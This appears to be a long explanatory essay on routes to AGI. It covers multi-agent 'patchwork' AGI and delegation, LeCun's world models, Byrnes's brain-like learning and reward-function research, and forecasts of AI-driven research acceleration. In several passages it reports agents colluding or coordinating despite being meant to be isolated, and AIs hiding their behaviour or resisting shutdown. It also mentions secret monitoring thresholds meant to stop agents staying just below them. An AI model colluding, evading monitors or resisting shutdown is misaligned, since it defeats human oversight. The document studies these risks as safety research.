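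A slightly cheaper specialist may not be worth using, though. Suppose a general model costs $1.20 for a job and a specialist costs $1.00. If finding the specialist, agreeing terms and checking its work cost another 30 cents, the general model is cheaper overall. Tomašev and colleagues accept that such transaction costs will determine how dense the network becomes. High costs would delay a patchwork AGI, while common standards that cut them to near zero could let the network grow faster than its safeguards.

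Better individual models have weakened another part of the case. Tomašev and colleagues argued that single agents fall short, noting that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. A year later, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A single agent with a search tool and the ability to run code can also attempt the whole financial report. The hypothesis now depends more on whether teams are cheaper or more reliable, and less on whether single agents are unable to do the work.

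If a patchwork AGI did form, people might not notice. Skills could accumulate gradually, or a better program for assigning tasks could suddenly make existing agents far more capable together. Developers test the systems they own, but this one might have no owner. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems in a wide range of subjects that no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. A group that included people would still count as AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and used people only for narrow or physical tasks.

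### Passing work from agent to agent

For general ability to emerge this way, agents have to hand work to one another reliably. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that present methods mostly use simple rules to split up tasks and neglect the transfer of authority and responsibility that delegation involves. Suppose agent A asks B for something and B passes part of it to C. If each agent carries out any request that its safety rules don't forbid, a small misreading of what A wanted can pass down the chain unquestioned. Tomašev and his colleagues want agents to stop and ask when a request is permitted but ambiguous.

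An agent also needs to know how far to trust another agent it hires, and current models tend to be overconfident about their answers. Trust matters less when the work is easy to check. An agent can accept a mathematical proof from a stranger if software verifies it, but open-ended research requires either a trusted agent or expensive oversight. Markets between unfamiliar agents should therefore develop first for easily checked work, which is also where single models have improved fastest.

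Shared standards address the more mechanical side of delegation. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects AI systems to data and tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to one another. Agents also need to prove whom they act for. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an owner, Alice, who issues her agent a digital credential to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. Alice can revoke the permission before it expires. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds limits on how many times an agent may pass on its authority, and permissions that are valid only if several people approve. Such credentials can show that an agent was allowed to act, but not that it understood the request.

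Errors also compound. Suppose a job has ten steps, all of them necessary, and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If failures are independent, the chance that the whole job succeeds is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

To reach 95 per cent for the whole job, each step would have to succeed about 99.5 per cent of the time. Checking helps considerably. If a checker catches 80 per cent of the failures and the agent gets one more try, the reliability of each step rises to $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.988$, and the whole job succeeds about 89 per cent of the time. But this assumes that the checker and the agent don't tend to make the same mistakes, which is doubtful if both are copies of one model.

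The same arithmetic applies to a single agent taking ten steps. The agent keeps everything it has learned in one place, whereas members of a team have to compress what they know into messages and can lose information at every handover. But team members can work in parallel and check one another. Which advantage matters more depends on the task.

### Measured gains and losses from agent teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and total computation. In each team, the members either worked in isolation and pooled their answers, debated as equals, reported to an orchestrator agent, or reported to an orchestrator while also talking to each other directly.

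| Task | One agent's success rate | Relative change, best team | Relative change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Workplace tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting game | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Across all of these, the average change was −0.3 per cent, but the effect clearly depended on the task. Financial analysis splits into parts, so one agent could study regulation and news while others read company filings or assessed the effect on operations. Teams with an orchestrator to combine their findings raised the success rate from 35 to 63 per cent. The crafting game required steps in a fixed order. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and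 the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting job was necessary. It used up its computation on messages between them.

The way agents were organised also mattered. Kim and colleagues estimated that isolated agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when an orchestrator checked the work before combining it. They also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, because there was less left to gain and coordination still added overhead. As models improve, single agents will pass that point on more tasks. Teams would then be worth using mainly on harder problems, so a patchwork might keep its advantage there while losing it on routine work.

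Adding ever more agents doesn't solve this. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rose with the number of agents, peaked and then declined, as repetition and conflicting arguments outweighed the benefit of more perspectives. The number of tokens used grew with the square of the team's size. This would be expected if every agent reads what every other agent writes, since $n$ agents then have $n(n-1)$ messages to read in each round, or 20 for five agents and 90 for ten. A hierarchy avoids much of this reading by limiting which agents communicate with each other, but it makes the result depend more on the orchestrator.

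Neither experiment is a full test of the patchwork hypothesis. Kim and colleagues used 2025 models, and their main comparisons paired one model at a time with each way of working, so they provide little evidence about agents with different skills. Holding computation fixed shows whether a team uses a given budget better than one agent does, but not what a very large team could achieve if someone paid for it. The results do support one part of the hypothesis, that a collective can be much more capable than its members on work that divides well, but they don't show that this extends to the full range of intellectual work.

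### Safety research on interacting systems

Most safety research studies one model at a time, but a group of agents can do harm even if each member passes every test. Suppose one agent is allowed to read customer records and another is allowed to send email. Each behaves properly on its own, but a request passed from one to the other could leak the records. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between verifying each agent's safety and assuring the safety of the whole system.

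Tomašev and colleagues propose closing the gap with four layers of safeguards, beginning with the market in which agents trade. They would run the market in a "sandbox", a controlled environment connected to the outside world only through monitored gates. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on a high-stakes job, an agent would pay a deposit, which it would lose if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Agents would also pay for harm to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95 per cent redundant with existing entries would pay a high fee, because the clutter makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone. If transactions suddenly surged, automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or halt trading.

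The next layer would set minimum standards for individual agents, such as resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to stop them. Stopping an agent is harder in a network, because someone also has to find and stop the work it has passed to others. Another layer would be monitoring for the clusters that might signal an emerging AGI. Some of the monitoring thresholds would be secret, since capable agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. The outermost layer is law and regulation. Company law already holds a firm responsible for what its employees do together, and Tomašev and colleagues think lawmakers could hold groups of agents responsible in a similar way.

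Much of this depends on someone running the market and controlling access to it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies agent economies by whether people create them deliberately and by how open they are to the outside. In one that arises spontaneously and is fully open, agents take part in the ordinary human economy. That is close to the case that most worries Tomašev and colleagues, and their market rules would be hardest to impose there. Safety checks also cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers pay extra for certified safety. The institutions that enforce the rules would also be targets, because whoever took control of them could switch off the safeguards.

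Monitoring also has to deal with collusion. Drexler thinks designers can prevent it by giving agents opposing roles as competitors, critics and monitors, training them differently, and restricting their communication. Each of these conditions can fail. Agents built on one model aren't trained differently, and economists have found that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by watching the market, without communicating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found for METR that OpenAI agents coordinated with one another even though they were meant to be isolated.

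Safety research for this path therefore looks partly like economics and the study of organisations. Researchers would test whole teams of agents for failures that don't appear when agents work alone. They would develop ways to detect collusion from transaction patterns and to trace a harmful result back through a long chain of requests. They would also measure how many agents one person can supervise before missing too many errors, a question management researchers have long asked about human staff.

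Ngo argued in 2019 that technical safety research should not focus mainly on this scenario. He thought unified agents were much more likely to cause a catastrophe, and reducing a large risk slightly can help more than nearly eliminating a small one. For example, cutting a 50 per cent risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5 per cent risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5.

That arithmetic works if the two risks are separate, but they overlap when people deploy general agents in large numbers. Tomašev and colleagues intend their safeguards for groups of AGIs too, so some of the research would be useful even if the patchwork hypothesis is wrong. For example, methods for tracing responsibility or detecting collusion don't require the agents to be narrow. Safeguards that depend on each agent being too limited to do much harm alone would not work for groups of AGIs.

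## The view that a different kind of learning system is needed

Some researchers think language models will remain very useful tools but will never become AGI, however much they are scaled up, given more memory or run together in groups, because they learn in the wrong way. Yann LeCun and Steven Byrnes have developed this view in particular detail. LeCun wants machines to learn how the physical world behaves by watching it. Byrnes, a physicist who works on AGI safety at the Astera Institute, expects someone to discover the brain's learning algorithm, or something close to it.

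### The case against extending language models

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that the power of LLMs comes almost entirely from imitating human text. Imitation quickly gives a model much of what people already know, but it is unclear how the model could go far beyond that. A person who doesn't understand a speaker will notice and ask her to explain, whereas an imitator learns to produce the kind of thing she says. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one, as the first users of Nicaraguan Sign Language did, but an LLM trained on text without grammar would not start producing grammar.

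That comparison isn't quite fair, because the children had one another and badly needed to communicate. A closer test would use a group of artificial agents that earn rewards for understanding each other. But the example separates the ability to absorb existing knowledge from the ability to build knowledge that nobody has yet, and the two are easy to confuse.

Today's models also learn by reinforcement, from their own successes. Byrnes replies in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) that this contributes less than people assume. Suppose an untrained network has a $10^{-100}$ chance of solving some problem, imitation raises the chance to 0.1 per cent, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90 per cent. In bits, the two contributions are

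$$\log_2 \frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}} \approx 322 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log_2 \frac{0.9}{10^{-3}} \approx 10$$

These numbers are invented, but Byrnes cites an experiment by Yue and colleagues that is consistent with the pattern they illustrate. When a model trained with reinforcement learning could solve a problem, the same model without that training could usually solve it too, given up to about a thousand attempts. He cautions that the experiment used older, openly available models. Liu and colleagues, however, report tasks that the original model failed no matter how many times it tried.

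The number of bits doesn't measure importance, though. The last ten bits turn a system that almost never works into one that usually does, and a reader of the essay pointed out that a general way of reasoning may take far fewer bits to store than a mass of trivia. Byrnes agrees that reinforcement learning matters a great deal in practice, but he claims it has mostly taught models when to use reasoning steps they had already learned from people. If so, models should be strongest where they have both human examples and answers that software can check, as in debugging. It is still unclear whether checkable answers alone can make them capable in fields for which people have no concepts.

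LeCun's case is more about what text leaves out. In July 2026 he was still calling LLMs a dead end, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He has often compared their training data with a child's. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, the child has received

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^6 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

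through the eyes alone. That is roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large LLM, and it is about things that fall, break and block each other. But most of it is repetitive, and people born blind are no less intelligent, so vision can't be essential. LeCun's point survives in a weaker form, since blind children also learn by touching and moving things.

His other well-known argument, that errors compound over the tokens of an answer as they do over the steps of an agent's job, has held up poorly. If one token in a thousand sends the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of 10,000 tokens has less than a one in 20,000 chance of staying right. But many errors are recoverable. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, and models that finish a week's worth of human work must be recovering from many mistakes.

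Doubts about scaling are common among AI researchers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a 2025 report on the future of the field, and 76 per cent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. This only weakly supports LeCun or Byrnes because the question was loosely worded. Someone who expects an LLM with a better memory to reach AGI could also have answered "unlikely", and respondents had to decide for themselves whether reinforcement learning counted as a current approach. They also answered before the advances of 2026.

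### LeCun's world models

In 2022, LeCun published his alternative, which is built around a world model, a component that predicts how the world will change, including in response to the system's own actions. An agent with a world model can predict what an action would do without carrying it out. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) explains that the agent can also take on a new task by changing only its goal, because its knowledge of how things move stays the same.

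The difficult choice is what the model should predict. A system that predicts every pixel of a street scene has to guess how each leaf on a tree will flutter, which is both unpredictable and irrelevant to someone crossing the road. LeCun's design, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract description of the scene instead. An encoder $E$ turns the current frame $x_t$ into a list of numbers, $s_t = E(x_t)$. A predictor $P$ takes those numbers and an action $a_t$ and guesses the description of the next frame. Training reduces the error

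$$\lVert P(s_t, a_t) - E(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Because the system doesn't have to redraw the picture, the encoder can ignore the leaves and keep the position of the car. But an encoder that gives every frame the same description reduces the error to zero without learning anything. Engineers add safeguards against this "collapse", such as a penalty when descriptions vary too little.

To plan, the system encodes its current situation and uses the predictor to work out where many possible sequences of actions would lead. A cost function scores the predicted results. The system then carries out the first action of the lowest-cost sequence, observes the new situation and replans. In LeCun's full architecture, engineers fix one part of the cost in advance, much as evolution fixed pain and hunger, and a learned "critic" estimates costs further ahead.

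The best-known working example is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. Other companies have built world models that do generate images. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Genie, which creates interactive environments, and NVIDIA's Cosmos, which is meant for training machines that act in the physical world.

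LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) in Paris. The company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion in its first three months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). In June, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported on new papers from LeCun's circle that gave a theoretical justification for JEPA's training target but found that current models are still brittle. The tasks these systems have been shown doing, such as moving a cup, take seconds, and no one has measured a trend for them, as METR has for language models, that could be used to forecast when they might run a project.

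Researchers also disagree about whether LLMs lack a world model. Oh distinguishes explicit world models, which a system can run forward step by step, from implicit ones, in which the predictive knowledge is spread through a network trained for something else. In a 2022 experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Text prediction can therefore produce some kind of world model, but researchers still disagree about whether such models are accurate enough to support long plans in domains more complex than Othello.

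The two paths may also merge. Zidan and colleagues describe systems that replace some steps of a written chain of thought with predictions from a latent world model, including a driving system that predicts the result of a manoeuvre before committing to it. A forecaster who considers only whether LLMs or world models will succeed could miss this combination, which would make much of the reasoning unreadable.

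### A learning algorithm like the brain's

As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises it, Byrnes divides the brain into two interacting systems, a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, centred on the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and rewards that shape what the learning subsystem learns, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry.

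Byrnes thinks that human intelligence comes from the brain's learning subsystem, which runs a fairly simple algorithm. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units with broadly similar layers, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit in a rather small genome. With that one design, humans invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Researchers have proposed dozens of theories of what the layers do, but the theories conflict, and simulations based on them are toy models. So in *Foom & Doom 1* he treats the cortex as proof that an undiscovered and far more powerful learning algorithm exists.

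Byrnes classes it as a form of actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. A learned world model predicts what will happen, an actor proposes what to do, and a critic estimates how much reward will follow. This is close to LeCun's architecture. LeCun is trying to build such a machine, but Byrnes hopes nobody will until someone knows how to make it safe.

The brain proves that a general learner is possible, but this leaves open whether an LLM could gain the same abilities by another route. Byrnes says he believes an LLM can't, and he doesn't try to demonstrate it.

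### Sudden arrival on little hardware

Byrnes guesses that the new algorithm could be trained to human level and run on about one consumer gaming chip, with a thousandth of the computation that went into LLMs in 2022. As a rough check, Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A gaming chip that performs $10^{14}$ operations a second would need about 290 days to do a thousandth of that, or $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations, and twenty chips would need about two weeks. The guess draws largely on Byrnes's opinions about exactly what the brain computes, so nobody can test it properly until they know the algorithm. Even if he is off by a factor of a hundred, a great many organisations could get the necessary hardware.

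He also expects very little warning. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that going from the first impressive system of this kind to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two years. An LLM gets near human level easily by imitation, but further gains are harder. A brain-like system has to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in chess and Go, so for years it would look much worse than an LLM. But whatever got it to human level should also take it further, just as AlphaZero needed little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman. Its developers could then give it more artificial neurons, run it faster and copy it.

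An objection in the style of Paul Christiano is that developers could compensate for the system's weaknesses by running it faster and in many copies earlier on, so that it would become useful gradually. Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck were slow to remove, and that he can't think of one. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest a possible bottleneck, which is that knowledge about the physical world has to be tested at the speed of the processes involved. That might slow the system's discoveries in chemistry more than its improvement at planning, programming or persuasion, and those abilities would be enough to make it dangerous.

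Another objection is that if a much better method existed, someone would have found it by now. In 2025 Byrnes answered by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was then still unproved despite a million-dollar prize. Its proof in November 2026 supports him by confirming that a problem can go unsolved for generations and still have a solution. But AI helped find the proof, which makes it harder to accept his prediction that LLMs will help find the new algorithm only in the way ordinary research tools do. Byrnes estimated, with little confidence, that AGI was "probably 5–25 years" away.

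### Copying a brain without understanding it

Whole brain emulation would avoid having to discover the algorithm. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described it in a 2008 roadmap as scanning a particular brain in enough detail to run it as a program. They listed three barriers. Scanning has to follow every nerve fibre and find every synapse, which requires a resolution of a few nanometres. Interpretation has to turn the images into a working model, although a picture of a synapse doesn't directly show how strong it is. Simulation needs computing power, which they estimated at $10^{18}$ operations a second for a fairly simple model of each neuron and $10^{22}$ for a detailed electrical one.

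The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reassesses the field under the slightly different headings of recording neurons' activity, mapping their connections, and building computer models of brain and body. Recording has become a separate barrier because a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how the neurons behave. Researchers have mapped the connections of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has some 600,000 times as many.

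Byrnes would prefer emulation to come first, because an emulated person would start out with human motives. But in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) he doubts that emulation could avert the danger once someone has built brain-like AGI. Even with a complete scan, he expects it to be slow and difficult to get an emulation running without changing the person's character. An emulation that thought much faster than everyone else would also have a kind of power that no human has had to handle. Safety research on emulation therefore includes neuroscience, such as finding cheaper ways to map the brain's connections, and the study of how a mind's values change when it has such speed and power.

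### Safety research on costs and rewards

Neither LeCun's machine nor Byrnes's has to think in words, so both would require the research on latent reasoning instead of monitors that read text. Researchers would also need to study how planners exploit errors in their own world models. A planner that compares thousands of imagined futures tends to choose those that its model predicts will turn out better than they really would.

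LeCun expects safety to come mostly from the system's design, with engineers building guardrails into the fixed part of the cost function. AMI advertises reliability and control, and Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun is not worried about that risk. Byrnes thinks LeCun's architecture leaves the alignment problem unsolved. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so people still have to write a function that leads to good behaviour in a system more capable than they are.

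Byrnes works on how to write that reward function. In *My AGI safety research—2025 review, '26 plans* he imagines future developers with a gap in their code labelled "reward function". At first they can try something obvious, watch the AI misbehave, switch it off and adjust the reward. That stops working once the AI is capable enough to hide its behavior or stop them from switching it off. Byrnes expects an AI that gets its abilities from reinforcement learning to be ruthless by default, because training strengthens whatever raises the score. He wants a literature on better reward functions to exist before anyone needs it.

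He has two general plans and thinks both have severe problems. One is to implant desirable motives directly and hope they survive as the AI keeps learning. The other, which he now favours, starts from human social instincts, because some people turn out kind and wise. His 2026 notes concentrate on two components.

- **Sympathy Reward** is the pleasure of believing that a friend is happy, and the displeasure of believing that they are suffering. An AI with nothing else might keep everyone permanently drugged.
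- **Approval Reward** is the same mechanism applied to what a friend feels about oneself. In people it grows into pride and a self-image, so that someone may refuse to lie even when nobody would find out.

Byrnes would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's pain or pick fights. Even so, he sees several ways the plan could fail. The AI might care about the wrong things, treating people the way people treat bacteria or spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Its concern for results might gradually overwhelm its pride in behaving well. And human decency may depend on a balance of power. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself being caught, but a superintelligence could be certain that it would never be caught. He argues both sides of this last worry at length.

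Continued learning adds a dilemma. If developers keep correcting the AI's sense of right and wrong with labelled examples, it will eventually meet situations, perhaps involving new technology, in which the labels no longer match what people intended. If the developers stop, the AI's concepts will change as it learns, and what it was taught about right and wrong will no longer mean the same thing to it.

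Byrnes currently prefers a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an AGI that takes pride in working out what is true and saying it even when nobody wants to hear it. It would have read-only access to books and websites, study the dangers of superintelligence, and discuss the options with people. He expects this to fail, but every alternative he can think of seems worse to him.

His stated aim for 2026 was to solve the alignment problem for brain-like AGI, make progress on it, or show that it has no solution. A solution would include pseudocode for reward functions and training environments, and an account of which parts developers could test in advance. The immediate questions were how an AGI with humanlike social instincts would behave and whether its desires would stay acceptable as it learned. The July notes mainly address the first question and leave the problem open.

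This forecast also changes which policies look useful. If tens of thousands of groups could train a dangerous system, governments would gain only a little from monitoring large data centres. Byrnes thinks help from the new AIs would come too late, because any of them able to do alignment research could more easily invent superintelligence. So preparation has to happen while the method still looks unimpressive.

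Nobody can yet test a reward function on a brain-like AGI. But the agenda doesn't depend entirely on Byrnes's forecast, because reinforcement learning already shapes LLMs. He believes that more reinforcement learning dilutes the human-like niceness LLMs get from imitation, and he regards it as a bad sign that a comparatively small amount has already produced ruthless behaviour. Research on rewards that don't have this effect would be worth doing whether AGI comes from LLMs or from a brain-like system.

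### When a language model does what it supposedly could not

The main objection to this view is that LLMs keep acquiring abilities that critics said would require a new method, such as reasoning through unfamiliar problems, correcting themselves and finishing long projects. Each success makes it harder to believe that the next missing ability is a permanent limit.

Byrnes has a good reply to part of this, which is that dramatic progress is compatible with his claim that LLMs recombine what people already know. Suppose a problem needs 20 correct steps in a row and a model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is $10^{-20}$, so it seems completely unable to solve it. If training raises the rate to 95 per cent, the chance becomes $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent. The model then seems to have a new ability, though it has learned no new kind of step.

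In July 2026 he applied the same idea to mathematics. He argued that specialists could understand recent AI results using concepts they already had, whereas a student needs years to absorb the ideas that human mathematicians built up over two centuries. He says AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can build a comparable body of knowledge from nothing, but that LLMs haven't done so. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so AlphaZero's success is weak evidence of how soon any system could do the same in business or politics.

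The reply protects the theory but makes it hard to test. Byrnes admits that he finds it hard to derive concrete predictions from the supposed limit. He is confident that LLMs will never wipe out humanity and then colonise the galaxy, and he leans towards thinking that they couldn't wipe out humanity at all. Neither prediction could be proved wrong in time to be useful. His more practical example, from 2025, is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human intervention. An LLM that did this would refute him, but safety researchers need evidence earlier.

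An earlier test would be a field in which software can check the answers but people have left almost no examples or concepts to imitate. The argument from imitation would be much weaker if LLMs mastered several such fields through reinforcement learning, and much stronger if they kept improving only where people had already supplied examples and concepts. Byrnes wrote in July that he couldn't recall a demonstration of LLMs mastering such a field this way.

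## The view that AI will do the research that removes the remaining barriers

Language models might design an AGI even if Byrnes is right that they can't become one. People who hold this view expect AI to take over most AI research and then find whatever is missing, whether that is better memory, an accurate world model or the brain's learning algorithm. A forecaster who agrees has less need to know what stands between present models and AGI. Such a forecaster would watch the barriers that keep present models from doing research well, because AI could work on the others afterwards.

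Much AI research seems to suit present models. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. The company gives each new model the same task of speeding up code that trains a small AI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speedups depend heavily on how slow the original code was, but people and models all started from the same code.

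### When the loop speeds up

In the feedback loop, AIs that do research find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more of these AIs or more capable ones, so the next improvement comes sooner. But ideas get harder to find as people and AIs use up the easy ones. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, as in the scaling law with two inputs, and let $R$ be the amount of research done per year. A simple growth model is

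$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,R\,A^{-1/r}$$

The left side is the growth rate of $A$, and $k$ is a constant. The factor $A^{-1/r}$ makes further gains harder as $A$ rises. The parameter $r$ is the number of times $A$ doubles when the total research ever done doubles, so a high $r$ means ideas are still fairly easy to find.

While people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Suppose instead that AIs do all of it on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ is proportional to $A$ and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{1-1/r}$. Growth keeps speeding up if $r$ is above 1, but if $r$ is below 1 it slows down even though the AI researchers keep getting better.

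Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A common way to include this is $R = L^{\alpha}C^{1-\alpha}$, where $L$ is research labour, $C$ is the computation available for experiments, and $\alpha$ is the relative importance of labour. If $L$ is proportional to $A$ and $C$ stays fixed, progress accelerates only when $\alpha r > 1$, and each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{1/r-\alpha}$ times as long as the one before.

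| $r$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last, if only labour matters ($\alpha = 1$) | The same, if labour and computation matter equally ($\alpha = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

If $r = 2$ and only labour matters, a first doubling that takes six months would be followed by doublings of about 4.2 and 3 months, and the formula implies infinitely many doublings within about 20 months. Some physical limit would stop this, though perhaps only after a great deal of progress. If computation matters as much as labour, the same $r$ gives steady growth and no explosion.

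Even this version may be too optimistic, because it assumes that extra thinking can make up for any shortage of chips. If testing an idea takes some minimum amount of computation, beyond a certain point more AI researchers add nothing, and growth on a fixed stock of chips slows down whatever the value of $r$. Davidson points out that many algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs, which makes such a minimum more plausible.

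In practice, laboratories keep buying chips, partly with money earned from better models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this as a second loop, in which revenue pays for computation. The combined revenue of leading AI companies seems to be accelerating, from 3.2-fold growth in 2024 to 8-fold annualised growth in early 2026, but Todd shows that this trend is easy to misread. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of revenue rises, even if neither company's growth rate changes.

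Estimates of $r$ don't settle whether progress would fizzle out or explode. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in a 2025 model for the research group Forethought, used values from 0.4 to 3.6, which allow either outcome.

### AI 2027 and the models that followed it

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, makes the best-known forecasts based on this loop. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario backed by quantitative forecasts. The forecasts center on a "progress multiplier", the number of months of algorithmic progress that a laboratory makes in one month with AI's help.

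AI 2027 first forecasts when AI will match the best human programmers at a laboratory's coding work, partly by extending METR's time horizons. For each later stage, it estimates how long people would take to get there without AI, then divides by how many times faster AI makes the research. If people alone would need four years and AI makes research eight times faster, the stage takes six months. The speedup grows from stage to stage, so the stages get shorter. In the scenario, AI triples the speed of algorithmic progress in January 2027, matches the best programmers in March and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year.

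That method uses one estimated number per stage to represent both the difficulty of new ideas and the shortage of computation. The group's next model, published in December 2025, represents them separately. It combines labour with computation for experiments, and assumes that each further gain requires more research. It also separately represents "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. An AI with better taste learns more from the same amount of computation, so progress could accelerate even if little is added.

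The forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's own median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and by late 2025 he was giving a date around 2030. The December model put full automation of coding about three years later than the original model, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In spring 2026, after time horizons had grown quickly, the group made its dates earlier by a year or more.

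Evidence from Anthropic has since challenged the assumption behind the later dates. METR found in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had been, well before AI had fully taken over its research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this speedup several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. Cotra says a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year, much sooner than the AI 2027 team and most other outside researchers had projected.

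### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

Most of these forecasters work outside the AI laboratories. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers who build or study AI systems, out of 182 invited. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at a leading AI company, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

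Field and colleagues recruited many participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and others through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample probably over-represents people who take the idea seriously. Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Concern is therefore not confined to outsiders, but we can't tell from this sample how widespread it is.

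Seventeen participants described roughly the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then handles parts of research projects while people set the direction, and finally runs whole projects. When asked what would change their minds, participants suggested milestones more concrete than most of the 34 abilities in Cremer and Whittlestone's appendix.

- An AI writes 10,000 lines of code, all correct. A professor said this would be enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a software library that researchers use to build neural networks.
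- An AI completes tasks that take a person 40 hours, which recent models have since reached on software work.
- An AI trains a model with 7 billion parameters almost entirely by itself, even if it can't do so reliably.
- An AI proposes a new approach to the later stages of training and shows that it works on a model of about 30 billion parameters.
- Models get better at judging research ideas, including in fields whose papers they were not trained on.
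- Researchers can no longer read an AI's reasoning, and later can't understand its achievements even when it tries to explain them.

Participants disagreed most about whether the path was already clear. Researchers at leading companies mostly thought incremental improvements would be enough, while academics more often thought conceptual breakthroughs would be necessary. Both groups may be biased. People who believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one student said that raising the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

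Participants agreed more about which part of research would be hard to automate. Fifteen, including both optimists and skeptics, distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part would be telling good ideas from bad ones, since an AI can generate any number of ideas. Eleven participants mentioned computation as a possible constraint, and five mentioned data.

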